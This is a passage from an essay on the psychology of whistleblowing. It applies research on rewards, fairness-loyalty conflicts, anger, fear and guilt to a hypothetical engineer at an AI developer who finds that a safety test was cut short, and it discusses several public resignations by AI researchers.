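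A reward would help our engineer much less. American programmes pay a share of the money the government recovers, so they pay nothing if the company has broken no law. Ending a test early may be dangerous but lawful, in which case R is zero. Beri and Baker recommend rewards for AI whistleblowers, but their proposal also depends on a sanction.

Where a reward exists, the chance of getting it may be low. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year, and only 47 people received an award. Most tips are useless, so an engineer with good documents would have better odds than those figures suggest. The money can also be slow to arrive. The settled cases that Dyck and colleagues describe took five to ten years.

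A small chance of a reward can still matter if the reward is large enough. With the invented numbers, a 5% chance of ten years' pay adds 0.5 to the value of an external report. This would raise the value from −0.2 to 0.3, and the silent engineer would go to the regulator.

### Whether payment displaces moral motives

A common worry is that rewards weaken the motives people already have for reporting. Someone who would have reported out of duty may not want to look or feel like a person who informs for money. If enough people react this way, a reward could reduce reporting.

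In Fiorin's experiment in Afghanistan, offering employees money for each absence they reported cut the share who reported from about 15% to 10% when absent colleagues could be punished. When no punishment could follow, the same payment raised the share from about 6% to 12%. Fiorin concludes that the employees disliked taking money to harm a colleague. In interviews a few months later, 42% thought that unpaid reporting was wrong, and 69% had reservations about paid reporting.

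Butler and colleagues looked for a similar effect. They expected rewards to make whistleblowers look greedy and so weaken the pull of public approval, but they found no sign of this. The reward worked very well when the public knew about the harm and could judge the whistleblower. It failed only when the public knew about the harm but couldn't comment. They suggest that the reward may have displaced a private moral motive in that setting, but they call this speculation because they didn't design the experiment to test it.

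Part of the disagreement may come from who the report hurts. Fiorin's participants were informing on colleagues they saw every day, often in small communities, while Butler's were reporting a manager they had just met, and the fine was a few dollars. If so, a reward is more likely to backfire if the blame for the shortened test would fall on an overworked tester at the next desk rather than on an executive.

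Beri and Baker, drawing on a paper by the economist Niklas Wallmeier, accept that the experiments conflict but think the benefits of rewards outweigh the drawbacks. Their own cases don't settle the matter. Financial motives were present in 27% of the cases and moral motives in at least 87%, but only four of the 30 people used a process that could have paid them. Beri and Baker also cite a study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers who had sued under the False Claims Act, and so could expect a share of any money recovered, but who named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives. This suggests that rewards and moral motives can coexist, although people who have sued for millions have an obvious reason to describe their motives as moral.

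At AI developers, rewards would probably produce more external reports of lawbreaking by the company. There is much less reason to expect rewards to help inside a team, where an engineer would be taking money to report a friend.

### People who report at a foreseeable loss

The account is weakest at explaining why people report when they can see that they will lose more than they gain. In 82% of the cases where Dyck and colleagues knew the employee's name, the employee alleged being fired, resigning under pressure or having their responsibilities significantly changed. Dyck and colleagues write that, given such consequences, the surprise is "that some talk at all". Al-Thani and Wright likewise argue that weighing costs and benefits can't explain why people come forward despite psychological trauma and little prospect of personal benefit.

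Some of these people may have underestimated how likely or how severe retaliation would be. Many of the whistleblowers in the fraud study said, "If I had to do it over again, I wouldn't." Others had less to lose than an outsider would assume. In 29% of the cases with a named employee, there was also a lawsuit for wrongful dismissal, and someone already dismissed no longer has that job to protect. Staying silent can also be risky, and in 35% of these cases employees seem to have spoken partly to avoid legal liability for the fraud.

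That still doesn't explain people like Kokotajlo, who knew how much he might lose, or the participants in Butler's experiment who chose to pay for a report that brought them no reward and the victims no compensation.

Using D, the discomfort of silence, as a term for conscience can account for a report that otherwise looks like a loss, but it explains the report only if we have other evidence of a strong conscience. Suppose our engineer's external report is worth −0.2 and silence would feel as bad as losing 0.3 years' pay. Reporting then comes out ahead at 0.1. Without other evidence, we could account for any act this way, by inferring a large D if the engineer reports and a small D if the engineer stays silent.

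Conscience can explain why someone reported only if it is measured separately from the report. There is some evidence of this kind. Butler and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Bartuli and colleagues, in which employees who were more altruistic or more concerned about ethical issues were more likely to report. Fiorin found that rewards reduced reporting only in schools where most employees opposed paid informing. Employees were interviewed about their attitudes after the experiment, which may have coloured their answers, but the interviews still provide evidence about their morals that does not depend on whether they reported.

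Fiorin's result also shows that D can't be a fixed sum. In the formula, a reward always makes reporting more attractive, but in the Afghan schools it made reporting less attractive, so the money must have changed how people felt about the act. The formula could let D shrink when a reward is offered and when a colleague may suffer, but it would then need a theory of conscience, and that theory would explain most of the behavior.

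Even a fixed D leads to one testable prediction. If any report relieves the discomfort equally, D adds the same amount to the internal and the external option. Conscience would then affect whether the engineer reports but not to whom, which would depend on the chances of success and retaliation. An engineer who, out of loyalty, first goes to a manager they expect to do nothing would be evidence against this simple version.

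None of these studies measured AI employees' moral convictions before they had to choose. Without separate evidence of what Kokotajlo valued, saying that he refused to sign because his freedom to speak was worth more to him than $2 million only restates the fact that he refused.

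## Conflicts between fairness, loyalty and the company's mission

An engineer who would gladly give up pay to see the shortened test finished may still hesitate to report it, because a friend ended it early. In the cost-benefit formula, the friend's trouble is one more loss to subtract. Research on value conflict instead describes an engineer who believes in both protecting the public and standing by colleagues, and who has no single act that satisfies both beliefs.

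Some of this research also measures people's values separately from their decision to report.

### When two values are nearly equal

Henik (2008), in *Mad as Hell or Scared Stiff?*, argued that models of whistleblowing relied too much on "cold" calculation. She proposed adding "hot" processes, meaning value conflict and emotions such as anger and fear. Her account of value conflict drew on the value pluralism model, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock developed in the 1980s to explain political reasoning.

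In Tetlock's model, when one of two conflicting values clearly matters more to people, they follow it, play down the other and decide quickly. When both matter a great deal and about equally, every option means giving up something important. People find such choices painful and reason about them in more complex ways, acknowledging the merits of each side and looking for a way to combine the two.

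Suppose four engineers rate the importance of public safety and of loyalty to their team out of 10. One who gives safety 9 and loyalty 3 will probably report the shortened test the same day, while one with the opposite ratings will drop the matter just as fast. A third, who gives safety 9 and loyalty 8, may agonise for a week, then ask the friend privately to run the missing tasks before anyone else hears about them. The fourth gives both values 2 and so feels little conflict.

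Henik proposed that value conflict affects how observers of wrongdoing decide whether to report it, and that it interacts with how they weigh the possible harms and benefits. For example, an engineer who learns that a report would end a friend's career may feel a stronger pull of loyalty, and may then start to doubt that reporting would work. Henik derived these proposals from theory and called for research to test them.

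The theory does not imply that people torn between fairness and loyalty stay silent more often. Careful thought may produce a better report, but it also takes time. If an AI model ships on Friday, an employee who deliberates for a week affects the release no more than one who stays silent.

*Understanding whistle-blowing* (Henik, 2015) later analysed 60 episodes from 50 in-depth interviews with whistleblowers and "inactive observers", people who saw wrongdoing and did not report it. Henik looked for combinations of conditions that accompany an outcome, instead of estimating each condition's average effect. She found two paths to whistleblowing and no profile that a company could use to screen out whistleblowers when hiring. The study is only a loose test of the idea about nearly equal values, because people described their decisions afterwards, and those who reported may remember being less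 torn than they were.

### The trade-off between fairness and loyalty

*The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* (Waytz, Dungan and Young, 2013) reports the best-known experiments on value conflict. In the paper, fairness requires treating everyone equally, and loyalty requires giving one's own group special treatment. The participants were workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks.

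| Study | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83 | Answer questions about their values, then say how likely they would be to report seven offences | Those who put fairness above loyalty were more willing to report (correlation of 0.28) |
| 2a | 142 | Write short essays in favour of fairness or of loyalty, then judge the same offences | Willingness of 4.98 out of 7 after fairness essays, 4.47 after loyalty essays |
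| 2b | 151 | The same, presented as two separate studies | 4.67 after fairness essays, 4.30 after loyalty essays |
| 3 | 135 | Recall a time when they reported someone, or chose not to | Reporters rated fairness as the stronger motive (7.98 against 4.72 out of 10); non-reporters rated loyalty as stronger (7.55 against 4.51) |
| 4 | 157 | Write about fairness or loyalty among online workers, then judge another worker's careless work | Reporting score of 4.36 out of 7 after fairness essays, 3.72 after loyalty essays |

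The offences in the first three studies ranged from taking $1 from a tip jar to a fatal stabbing, and the offender could be a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. A correlation of 0.28 is modest, since it accounts for about 8% of the variation in people's answers.

In Study 2a, the essays mattered most when the offender was close to the participant. Willingness to report a relative was 4.44 after the fairness essays and 3.56 after the loyalty essays. For a stranger, the figures were almost the same (5.48 and 5.37). Waytz and colleagues had not predicted this, but it makes sense that loyalty would hold our engineer back more if a friend ended the test than if an executive they had never met did.

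Study 3 deals with real events, but people may have chosen their reasons afterward. When asked directly, non-reporters rated loyalty as a strong motive. But independent readers found loyalty among the reasons in only 36 of the non-reporters' 74 written accounts, so the direct question may have prompted some of the high ratings.

Only Study 4 let participants report someone. They saw work attributed to an earlier participant who had ignored the instructions for a typing task, and said whether the researchers should block that person from future studies and whether the person had broken any rules. The researchers had invented the offender, and participants lost nothing by reporting. Waytz and colleagues acknowledged in a newspaper article that a five-minute writing task will not make government contractors leak secrets.

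### What predicted reporting among government employees

In *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*, Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019) used a 2010 survey of 42,020 American federal employees to test whether these values matter in real workplaces. Chicago Booth's summary for general readers, *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality*, gives the full figure, but most of those employees had seen no wrongdoing. The analysis of actual reporting compares 1,764 people who had reported illegal or wasteful activity in the past year with 1,312 who had seen it and not reported it.

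Dungan and colleagues grouped the survey questions into 14 factors, including job satisfaction, fear of reprisal and two kinds of moral concern. Concern for people beyond the employee's immediate group had the strongest link to reporting. Each extra point on its five-point scale was associated with 32% higher odds of having reported, while each extra point on the four-point loyalty scale was associated with 12% lower odds.

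About 57% of the people in this analysis had reported. For someone with that chance of reporting, and with other factors unchanged, scoring one point higher on concern for others would correspond to a chance of about 64%, and scoring one point higher on loyalty to a chance of about 54%. The loyalty result weakened to the edge of statistical significance once Dungan and colleagues accounted for how often the wrongdoing happened and how much it cost. Doubts about whether the evidence was good enough or the problem serious enough were linked to silence slightly more strongly than loyalty was, which matters for our engineer, who has only a log file.

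Fear of reprisal predicted what people said they would do in a hypothetical case but not whether they had reported a real one. Fear could still have deterred some people from reporting. People answered after the event, and some who reported may have become more fearful because of what happened next, which would hide any earlier deterrent effect.

The same timing problem affects the moral concerns. Someone who has reported a superior may come to see themselves as standing up for others, and someone who stayed silent may explain their silence as loyalty. Respondents also knew that the survey covered whistleblowing. Since it reached only current employees, it missed anyone who had reported wrongdoing and then left government.

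The loyalty scale may also capture worries unrelated to loyalty. It covers how far worries about getting someone into trouble, damaging relations with co-workers or seeming disloyal would affect a decision to report. An employee can fear bad relations with co-workers without feeling loyal to them. The scale for concern for others, in turn, may partly measure loyalty, because it includes the statement "I am prepared to make enormous sacrifices for the good of the agency". Dungan and colleagues accept that some people might agree with this statement out of loyalty.

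A second study addressed the timing problem by asking 150 working adults about their values before they learned that whistleblowing would come up. Concern for others and loyalty were the only factors that predicted willingness to report. But the wrongdoing in this study was imaginary, so neither study measured people's values before observing their real behaviour.

In the federal survey, neither moral concern predicted whether people reported internally or externally. That fits the simplest version of the cost-benefit account, in which conscience adds equally to the motivation for every kind of report. But only 359 people had reported externally, so the survey could easily have missed a small effect. Employees were more likely to report internally if they thought their organisation was fair and if it had taught them their rights and how to report.

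Dungan told Chicago Booth that organisations focus on increasing the benefits of reporting and ignore people's moral concerns. He may be right, but his advice only works if changing those concerns would change behaviour, which a survey taken at one point in time can't show. The evidence also comes from public servants. Of the wrongdoing they described, 60% was waste and only 4% was a danger to public health or safety, the category closest to a safety failure at an AI developer.

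### Loyalty as a reason to report

In 2020, Sophie Zhang, whom Facebook had recently fired, leaked a memo alleging that the company had let politicians misuse its platform. She said she had been "caught between my loyalties to the company and my loyalties to the world". *Conflicting Loyalties* (van Houwelingen, Bobocel and Okimoto, 2025) uses her case to argue that many whistleblowers have to choose between loyalty to a small group and loyalty to a larger group that contains it.

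Their experiments also cast some doubt on the earlier ones. In two studies, with 393 and 192 participants, they had people write in favour of loyalty or fairness, much as Waytz and colleagues had done. They found no overall difference in reporting between the two groups in either study.

The second study used the careless typist again and varied when the offence had supposedly happened. When it was 24 hours earlier, people in the loyalty group gave lower reporting scores than those in the fairness group (4.44 against 5.41 out of 7). When it was 12 months earlier, the gap disappeared (5.09 against 4.76). The researchers suggest that distance in time makes people think more abstractly, so they feel loyal to the whole community of workers, which careless work harms, and less loyal to the person who did it.

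That explanation is plausible but not yet well established. The rise in the loyalty group from 4.44 to 5.09 is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which assumes the direction of the effect in advance. Distance also lowered reporting in the fairness group, which nobody had predicted. If the explanation holds, our engineer might be more likely to report when thinking about everyone who will use the model than about the friend at the next desk.

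Loyalty to the smaller group can also encourage reporting. *The psychology of whistleblowing* (Dungan, Waytz and Young, 2015) cites work by psychologist Dominic Packer, who found that people who identify strongly with a group are willing to dissent when they think the group is harming itself, while those who identify weakly tend to keep quiet. *Making Sense of Whistle-Blowing's Antecedents* (Vadera, Aguilera and Caza) suggests that attention to identity could help explain why studies of whistleblowers' personal characteristics give inconsistent results.

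Buhrmester (2013), in *Understanding the Cognitive and Affective Underpinnings of Whistleblowing*, studied an extreme form of this attachment called identity fusion, a visceral feeling of "oneness" with a group. In a preliminary study, people's fusion with their organisation was associated with whether they said they had reported wrongdoing at work. In a later laboratory experiment at the University of Texas, students sat a test during which an actor, posing as another participant, cheated. Buhrmester recorded whether the students reported the cheating unprompted and whether they then made a formal report.

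Students who felt strongly fused with the university were more likely to do both. Anger and a sense of personal responsibility seemed to drive the unprompted reports. Weakly fused students tended to leave the formal report to others, as bystanders often do in an emergency. Buhrmester could not assign students to feel fused, so strongly fused students may have differed in other ways.

These results are consistent with the fairness-loyalty studies because the loyalty was to different parties. In most of those studies, loyalty meant protecting the offender. In Buhrmester's experiment, the student felt loyal to the university, which the offender was harming, and could protect it by exposing one cheat.

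Our engineer is in a similar position if a single tester cut the test short against company policy. The engineer's decision is harder if senior managers made that choice, because exposing them may also damage the company. We can't apply the experiment to that case, or to external reports, because the students reported to someone inside their own university. But Sherron Watkins, whom Buhrmester discusses, spent months trying to correct senior executives at Enron through internal memos and meetings because she was attached to the company.

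### When the mission is safety

Scripps News describes Anthropic as having positioned itself as safety-first and notes that its founders left OpenAI citing concerns about governance. People who join such a company for its mission can feel loyal to their colleagues, the company and the mission itself, and the mission can be a reason to stay quiet as well as to speak out.

The first argument for staying is that an engineer inside the company can see the next test plan and argue for a better one. An engineer who goes public will probably lose that access, and a successor may care less about safety. Managers may also share less with the rest of the safety team. If the company is more careful than its rivals, a scandal could help a developer that runs fewer tests and has no employees who complain about its testing.

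An engineer can check part of the argument for staying to influence safety decisions by listing the decisions that safety staff changed in the past year. If the list is empty, the influence may be imaginary. The argument can also justify staying indefinitely, since there will always be another release to influence. An engineer can guard against this by writing down in advance what the company would have to do for staying to no longer make sense.

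The company's mission can be a reason to speak up. If the mission is to protect the public, the company is only a means to that end, and an engineer who hides a skipped test puts the company ahead of its mission. Respected safety researchers also make the company more credible. If they know that it has skipped tests and say nothing, regulators and customers may trust it more than they should.

This argument can mislead too. "Safety" is vague enough that two equally committed colleagues can draw opposite conclusions from it, and the one who speaks up may be wrong. A disclosure could also reveal how to misuse the model or which dangerous abilities the company's safeguards fail to block.

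Much of the disagreement between these arguments is about facts. Suppose an engineer cares only about how many dangerous gaps in testing the company closes. In this invented example, going public has a 0.3 chance of closing the current gap but ends the engineer's influence. Staying quiet has a 0.05 chance of closing it, plus a 0.1 chance of closing an equally serious gap at each later release. Staying quiet closes 0.35 gaps on average over three later releases, more than going public does, but only 0.25 over two, which is fewer. The better choice depends on how long the engineer's influence would last, even though the engineer's values are the same in both cases.

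An employee deciding whether to report a safety concern may feel torn between two values when better information would settle the matter. Imagining the loss of all influence at the company can help clarify the motive for staying silent. An engineer who would report in that case was probably staying silent to keep their influence, while one who still would not may be acting from loyalty to colleagues or from fear.

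An engineer can report a concern internally and keep the job, so reporting and staying conflict less than they seem to. The conflict becomes severe when the internal report doesn't get the concern addressed.

### Two public resignations

Two researchers resigned in February 2026 and published their reasons. One of them, Mrinank Sharma, had led safeguards research at Anthropic. In a letter posted on X, he wrote, "I continuously find myself reckoning with our situation. The world is in peril." According to Scripps News, he also suggested that it had become difficult to ensure the organisation's principles truly guided its actions.

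Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, announced her resignation in a *New York Times* essay, "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit." She objected to the prospect of advertising in ChatGPT, where users confide medical fears and relationship problems. She argued that advertising would reward the company for shaping users' behaviour in ways that "we don't have the tools to understand, let alone prevent". The erosion of OpenAI's principles in pursuit of engagement, she wrote, "may already be underway". OpenAI did not respond to Scripps News, but had previously said it was exploring sustainable ways to earn revenue.

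Hitzig and Sharma both judged their companies by the companies' own principles, in effect arguing that the mission required them to speak. Sharma's warning is much broader than Hitzig's objection, which names a product decision and explains how it would cause harm. It is still doubtful whether Hitzig's essay counts as whistleblowing under Near and Miceli's definition, because the press had already reported the advertising plans. By resigning, both gave up whatever influence they had inside their companies, so they either thought it was worth little or thought something else mattered more.

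Their published reasons are weaker evidence of what motivated them. Hitzig was writing to persuade newspaper readers, and an essay about advertising and privacy is more persuasive without a list of private grievances. Sharma's readers on X probably included former colleagues and possible future employers. People often leave a job for several reasons and publish the most respectable one. That reason can still be true, but it is hard to tell how much it influenced the decision. Colleagues who shared these concerns but stayed had much less reason to publish anything, so they rarely explain their decision publicly.

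## How anger, fear and guilt affect the decision

Henik wanted to add two "hot" processes, value conflict and emotion, to models of whistleblowing. An engineer who has decided that public safety matters more than a friend's career may still be angry or frightened about the shortened test, and anger and fear can lead to opposite choices. Henik drew on appraisal theory, which tries to explain why the same event makes one person angry and another afraid.

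### From an event to an emotion to an action

An appraisal is a person's reading of an event. Hollings applies a detailed version of the theory to whistleblowers, the psychologist Klaus Scherer's Component Process Model. In this model, a person makes four kinds of check:

1. Relevance: does this affect me or people I care about?
2. Implications: what is likely to follow, and does it help or hurt my goals?
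3. Coping: can anyone control this, do I have the power to influence it, and could I adjust to the result if not?
4. Significance: does it fit my own values and society's norms?

A person's judgments about a situation produce an emotion, which prepares them for a certain kind of action. According to Scherer, people who face a threat and think they have control and power over it tend to get angry and fight back. People who think they lack both tend to feel fear and withdraw, and if they also can't adjust to the outcome, they may become resigned or despairing. The emotion doesn't determine the decision, since a furious employee can still choose to say nothing.

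For someone deciding whether to report, the most important readings are who is to blame, how certain the outcome is, and whether they can change it. In simplified form, they combine like this:

| Emotion | Who is to blame? | How certain is the outcome? | Can I change it? | What the emotion favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | Someone else | Fairly certain | Yes | Confronting or reporting |
| Fear | Often unclear | Uncertain | Hardly | Avoiding the danger |
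| Guilt | Me, for something I did or failed to do | Fairly certain | Yes, I can make amends | Repairing the harm |
| Shame | Me, as a person | Fairly certain | Hardly | Hiding |
| Hopelessness | Anyone or no one | It will go badly | No | Giving up |

In practice, an engineer can be angry with a manager, afraid of dismissal and ashamed of having waited, all in one afternoon. Psychologists also disagree about the order in which people make the checks. Scherer expected the moral check to come last, while others think people repeat the whole set, so that a new fact can turn one emotion into another.

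### An angry and a fearful reading of the same test

Suppose the same manager has now stopped three tests early, the last one despite a tester's written warning, and will decide the engineer's promotion next month.

An angry engineer concentrates on the written warning. The manager is clearly to blame, because she knew what she was leaving out and chose the launch date anyway. The engineer also has the log file and knows someone on the safety team who would read it. All of this makes the engineer more likely to report, perhaps before the end of the day.

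A frightened engineer focuses on the uncertainties. The missing tasks might have revealed nothing, or they might have shown that the model is dangerous. The manager might guess who complained. The engineer can't control any of this, so waiting until after the promotion decision feels safer, but by then the company will have released the model.

Management researchers' models include similar predictions. *Deciding to speak up or to remain silent following observed wrongdoing* (Edwards, Ashkanasy and Gardner, 2009) proposed that specific emotions influence whether employees report or stay silent. *Investigating the role of discrete emotions in silence versus speaking up* (Kirrane, O'Shea and colleagues, 2017) summarises the predictions that anger and guilt lead people to speak, while shame and fear of the consequences lead them to stay silent. Gundlach and colleagues had already predicted the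 same effects for anger and fear.

Kirrane and colleagues also cite a 2009 paper by Kish-Gephart and colleagues that strongly links fear to silence. One form is "defensive silence", in which an employee sees a better course of action, weighs the options and says nothing for fear of the consequences. The employee still deliberates, but fear affects what they take into account.

### How feelings change the estimates

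In Henik's model, emotion and calculation influence each other. *To Whistleblow or Not to Whistleblow* (McIntosh, Higgs and colleagues, 2017) connects this idea to an earlier finding by the psychologists Lerner and Keltner that fearful people judge future events more pessimistically and angry people more optimistically.

The invented numbers from the cost-benefit account illustrate how much this could matter. In that example, an internal report had a 0.3 chance of success and a 0.15 chance of retaliation, which gave it a value of 0.75. An angry engineer might put these chances at 0.4 and 0.1, which raises the value to 0.4 × 4 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.3. A frightened engineer might put them at 0.15 and 0.3, which lowers the value to 0.15 × 4 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.3, and so stay silent.

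An angry engineer's estimates may be no more accurate than those of another engineer with the same evidence. If the company punishes most people who complain, an engineer who puts the chance of retaliation at one in ten will be badly unprepared for it.

Employees' expectations about whether reporting will work also affect their emotions. If a frightened engineer learns that the safety team got the last two complaints fixed, reporting looks more likely to work. The engineer now has some control over the outcome, and fear may turn into anger at their manager. If the safety team ignored both complaints, the engineer may lose hope.

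Hollings argues that Henik's model seems to focus on whether an event is right or wrong and to neglect whether the person can do anything about it. One of his four New Zealand cases illustrates this neglected factor. A journalist asked an employee of an educational trust to corroborate documents suggesting that her employer, a prominent member of parliament, was stealing from the trust. She was very frightened, partly because unknown people were threatening her with violence. A police officer told her that the journalist was reliable, and she realized that helping him could send her employer to prison.

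She still did not act, because she thought it wrong to speak ill of people she knew well. Then she heard her employers vilify her on national radio and television. This made her extremely angry. She talked to her husband and a close friend and decided to help the journalist. The politician and the politician's husband later went to prison for fraud.

Hollings thinks her sense of power and her moral views both had to change before anger could push her to act. That fits the sequence of events, but so does the simpler explanation that a public insult made her angry enough to retaliate.

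### Guilt, shame and hopelessness

To be angry, an engineer has to blame someone else, but they may have helped cause the problem themselves. Suppose the engineer in our example co-wrote the summary that described the shortened test as complete. If they feel guilty about signing something false, they can correct it by telling the safety team. But if they feel ashamed of being someone who goes along with this, a report would expose that to everyone.

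In the cost-benefit formula, guilt is part of the discomfort of silence (D). According to appraisal theory, this discomfort should be greater when the engineer took part in the wrong and can still put it right. *Moved to speak up*, a theoretical paper in the journal *Human Relations*, suggests that employees are more likely to voice a concern if someone's suffering makes them feel guilt, sympathetic concern or anger on that person's behalf. AI employees may find it hard to feel these emotions because the people a dangerous model might hurt are unknown and have not suffered yet.

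Shame could be especially a problem for the people with the best evidence, since they often took part in the work. The trust employee in New Zealand had taken a small amount of money from the trust in place of unpaid wages, and a court had convicted her for it. Hollings describes her shame as one reason she was so reluctant to help the journalist. Delay can also turn guilt into shame, because if the engineer waits six months to report the false summary, the engineer has to explain the delay as well.

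Hopelessness makes silence more likely even when the engineer is in no danger. Kirrane and colleagues asked employees on management courses in Ireland to recall a recent time they had chosen to stay silent at work, and 108 gave usable answers. Of the reasons that fitted one of the study's three types, 42% involved resignation or disengagement, 32.4% involved helping or protecting others, and 25.6% involved self-protection. After staying silent out of resignation, people most often reported feeling isolated or powerless (28%) or frustrated (26%). These feelings followed the silence, so they can't have caused it, but they could make people more likely to stay silent next time.

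Anger can also turn into resignation. In another of Hollings's cases, a manager at a men's prison learned that staff were abusing colleagues. She was a lawyer who knew her rights, and she complained at once. When her immediate superior reprimanded her, she went to a more senior manager. The prison service then suspended her, and she eventually quit. Her view of the abuse stayed the same, but Hollings thinks she became resigned and withdrew once she realised how little control she had.

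Edwards, Lawrence and Ashkanasy (2016), in *How Perceptions and Emotions Shaped Employee Silence*, used public transcripts to study Bundaberg Hospital in Australia, where staff had to decide how to respond to the surgeon the press called "Dr Death". They concluded that deciding whether to voice concerns was an ongoing process there too, and that emotions, people's efforts to make sense of events, and critical incidents all influenced it. Blenkinsopp and Edwards (2008), in *On not blowing the whistle*, used accounts from a clinical setting and coined the phrase "cues for inaction" to help explain how silence about wrongdoing arises and persists. For our engineer, such a cue might be a cheerful launch email from the head of safety, who the engineer assumes must know about the test.

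### Whether anger leads people to report

A study at a cement plant in India with 1,500 employees suggests that anger leads people to report wrongdoing. Abhijeet Vadera, then a graduate student at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues surveyed and interviewed workers there. According to the University of Illinois' *Emotions an overlooked key to whistle-blowing, study says*, 40% of respondents had witnessed wrongdoing. Half of these people had not reported it, for reasons including fear of retaliation and doubt that management would act. Vadera said the survey showed that people reported mostly because they were "absolutely angry" about something unfair. Almost all the whistleblowers he interviewed cried.

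The press release does not state how many people answered the survey or whether the witnesses who stayed silent were less angry than those who reported. If both groups were equally angry, anger can't explain why only one group reported.

Whistleblowers may also misremember why they reported. They know how their cases turned out, and anger at an injustice makes a better explanation than irritation with a boss. Those who suffered retaliation may remember their later anger as if it came first. Hollings asked about emotion only if his interviewees raised it, and all four mentioned anger without prompting. This makes it less likely that he suggested it to them, but their memories could still be wrong. He also chose people whose disclosures had led to criminal proceedings or official inquiries, so we can't learn from his cases how many angry people said nothing.

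Experiments avoid some of these problems, but few have been done. Of the 217 studies in the 2021 review by Nicholls and colleagues, only six dealt with emotion. Two linked anger to a greater willingness to report, one linked anxiety about the wrongdoing to greater willingness, and one linked hopelessness to less willingness. The other two found a link with emotion but did not specify which one.

The appraisals themselves have better support. In the same review, 18 of 19 studies found that people who felt personally responsible were more willing to report, and all six studies of perceived control found that people who felt able to report were more willing to do so. These results fit appraisal theory, but they don't show that appraisals affect the decision through emotion. An engineer could conclude "this is my job and I can fix it" and send the report without feeling much emotion.

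Kirrane and colleagues tested emotion more directly in an experiment with 80 full-time employees. Employees tended to speak up about a transgression after feeling intense anger and to stay silent when their anger was milder. Fear showed no such pattern. The researchers deliberately studied situations less ethically charged than most whistleblowing, so the results may not hold for someone who has found a dangerous fault in an AI model.

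McIntosh and colleagues gave a more serious case to 534 graduate students taking a compulsory ethics course at an American university. In the case, a researcher discovers that published results don't match the data, and the apparent culprit is either a peer or the researcher's academic adviser. The students said whether they would report it and wrote about how they felt about their decision. Trained judges then rated the emotion in their answers from 1 to 5.

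When the culprit was a peer, 235 of 269 students (87%) said they would report, compared with 205 of 264 (78%) when it was the adviser. (One passage in the paper swaps the reporters and non-reporters, contradicting the paper's table.) Answers about the adviser scored higher for active negative emotion (distress, guilt, anger, panic and fear), at 1.88 against 1.69. But these scores didn't reliably differ between students who said they would report and those who said they wouldn't. In the adviser cases, the two groups' scores were almost identical (1.87 and 1.88).

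This is weak evidence against appraisal theory, because the category combines anger and guilt, which should encourage reporting, with fear, which should discourage it, so the effects could cancel out. Students who would report the adviser did show more positive emotions, such as confidence and relief. But they were describing how they felt about a choice they had already made, so the relief may have come from making it.

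### When anger makes employees more cautious

DeCelles, Sonenshein and King found that anger can also hold employees back. Kellogg Insight's *Why Anger Gets in the Way of Employee Activism* (2020) describes their three studies of people who support a social cause. The first surveyed 103 people in the finance industry who sympathised with Occupy Wall Street, the 2011 protest movement against the power of banks. Angrier respondents were significantly less likely to plan any action to support it. Among 160 activists camped in a New York park, anger was weakly associated with more action, but the result was not statistically significant.

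A second survey, of employees who wanted to advance social change within businesses, suggested a reason. Angrier employees were more afraid of reprisal at work, and those who were more afraid were less likely to plan any action.

The third study was an experiment with full-time employees. The researchers assigned some to think as insiders about an issue related to their own job, and others to think as outsiders. Half of each group then described what made them most angry about their issue, while the other half described the issue dispassionately. Everyone wrote a letter to a manager and rated how likely they were to take action at work.

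| Role in the experiment | Intention to act after writing angrily (out of 5) | Intention to act after writing dispassionately (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Insider | 3.88 | 4.15 |
| Outsider | 4.35 | 3.85 |

Writing angrily increased fear of career damage in both groups, but that fear helped reduce the intention to act only among insiders. King thinks employees worry about seeming hot-tempered, because most employers prefer people to stay calm.

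Our engineer is an insider, so these results seriously challenge the simple view that anger leads to reporting. But they concern supporting a cause at work, which is a different decision from reporting a shortened test. Supporting a cause usually means arguing for change over a long period, and an employee can put it off without hiding anything. An engineer reporting a shortened test has a log file, a release date and a specific request. Appraisal theory can also explain part of the result, since an employee who is angry at their company but has no power over it should soon become afraid. If that explanation is right, anger will help only when the engineer has somewhere to take the report and some reason to expect fair treatment.

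Anger can also lead an employee to blame the wrong person. Lindebaum and Geddes (2015), in *The place and role of (moral) anger in organizational behavior studies*, distinguish moral anger, which mainly serves other people, from personal anger, such as a driver's anger at someone who takes their parking space. They acknowledge critics' concern that people may call their anger moral when it is only self-serving. An engineer whose manager passed them over for promotion last year may readily believe that the manager cut a safety test deliberately, and may miss that an executive set the launch date.

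Under their definition, anger is moral only if the person expresses it and acts on it, which excludes everyone who felt the same outrage and stayed silent. The definition therefore would not help a researcher test whether anger causes reporting. They also allow that one act can serve both the angry person and other people, which seems right. For example, the trust employee in New Zealand acted after a personal insult, and the fraud was real.

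### Fear of the technology and fear of the employer

Fear encourages silence only if silence seems safer than reporting. An engineer who fears the manager can avoid the danger by saying nothing. But silence won't protect an engineer who fears what the model will do, because the company will still release it on Friday. Reporting is then the best available way to avoid the danger. The study of anxiety in the 2021 review linked anxiety to more reporting. Its participants were anxious about the wrongdoing, which may explain the result.

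An employee can fear both retaliation and a disaster. Retaliation could come within days and would harm only the employee, while a disaster might never happen and would harm everyone else too. So even someone who thinks a disaster would be far worse may fear retaliation more. In *Examining Whistleblowing Intention*, a survey of telecoms employees in Pakistan, people who expected more retaliation were more inclined to stay silent. But the survey of American federal employees linked fear of reprisal only to what people said they would do, so the effect of that fear on real decisions remains uncertain.

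AI staff spoke unusually openly about fear in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives". In a New York Times article carried by The Irish Times, he said incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in had increased his concern that companies could not control their models. He said his decision to leave was "mostly a gradual emotional thing and eventually it kind of snapped".

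That sounds like the repeated reappraisal that some psychologists describe, in which new events slowly change how a person feels. Coxon did not say whether the feeling that snapped was fear, anger or something else. His accusation that the companies are gambling fits anger because it blames them for a choice, and his worry about control fits fear.

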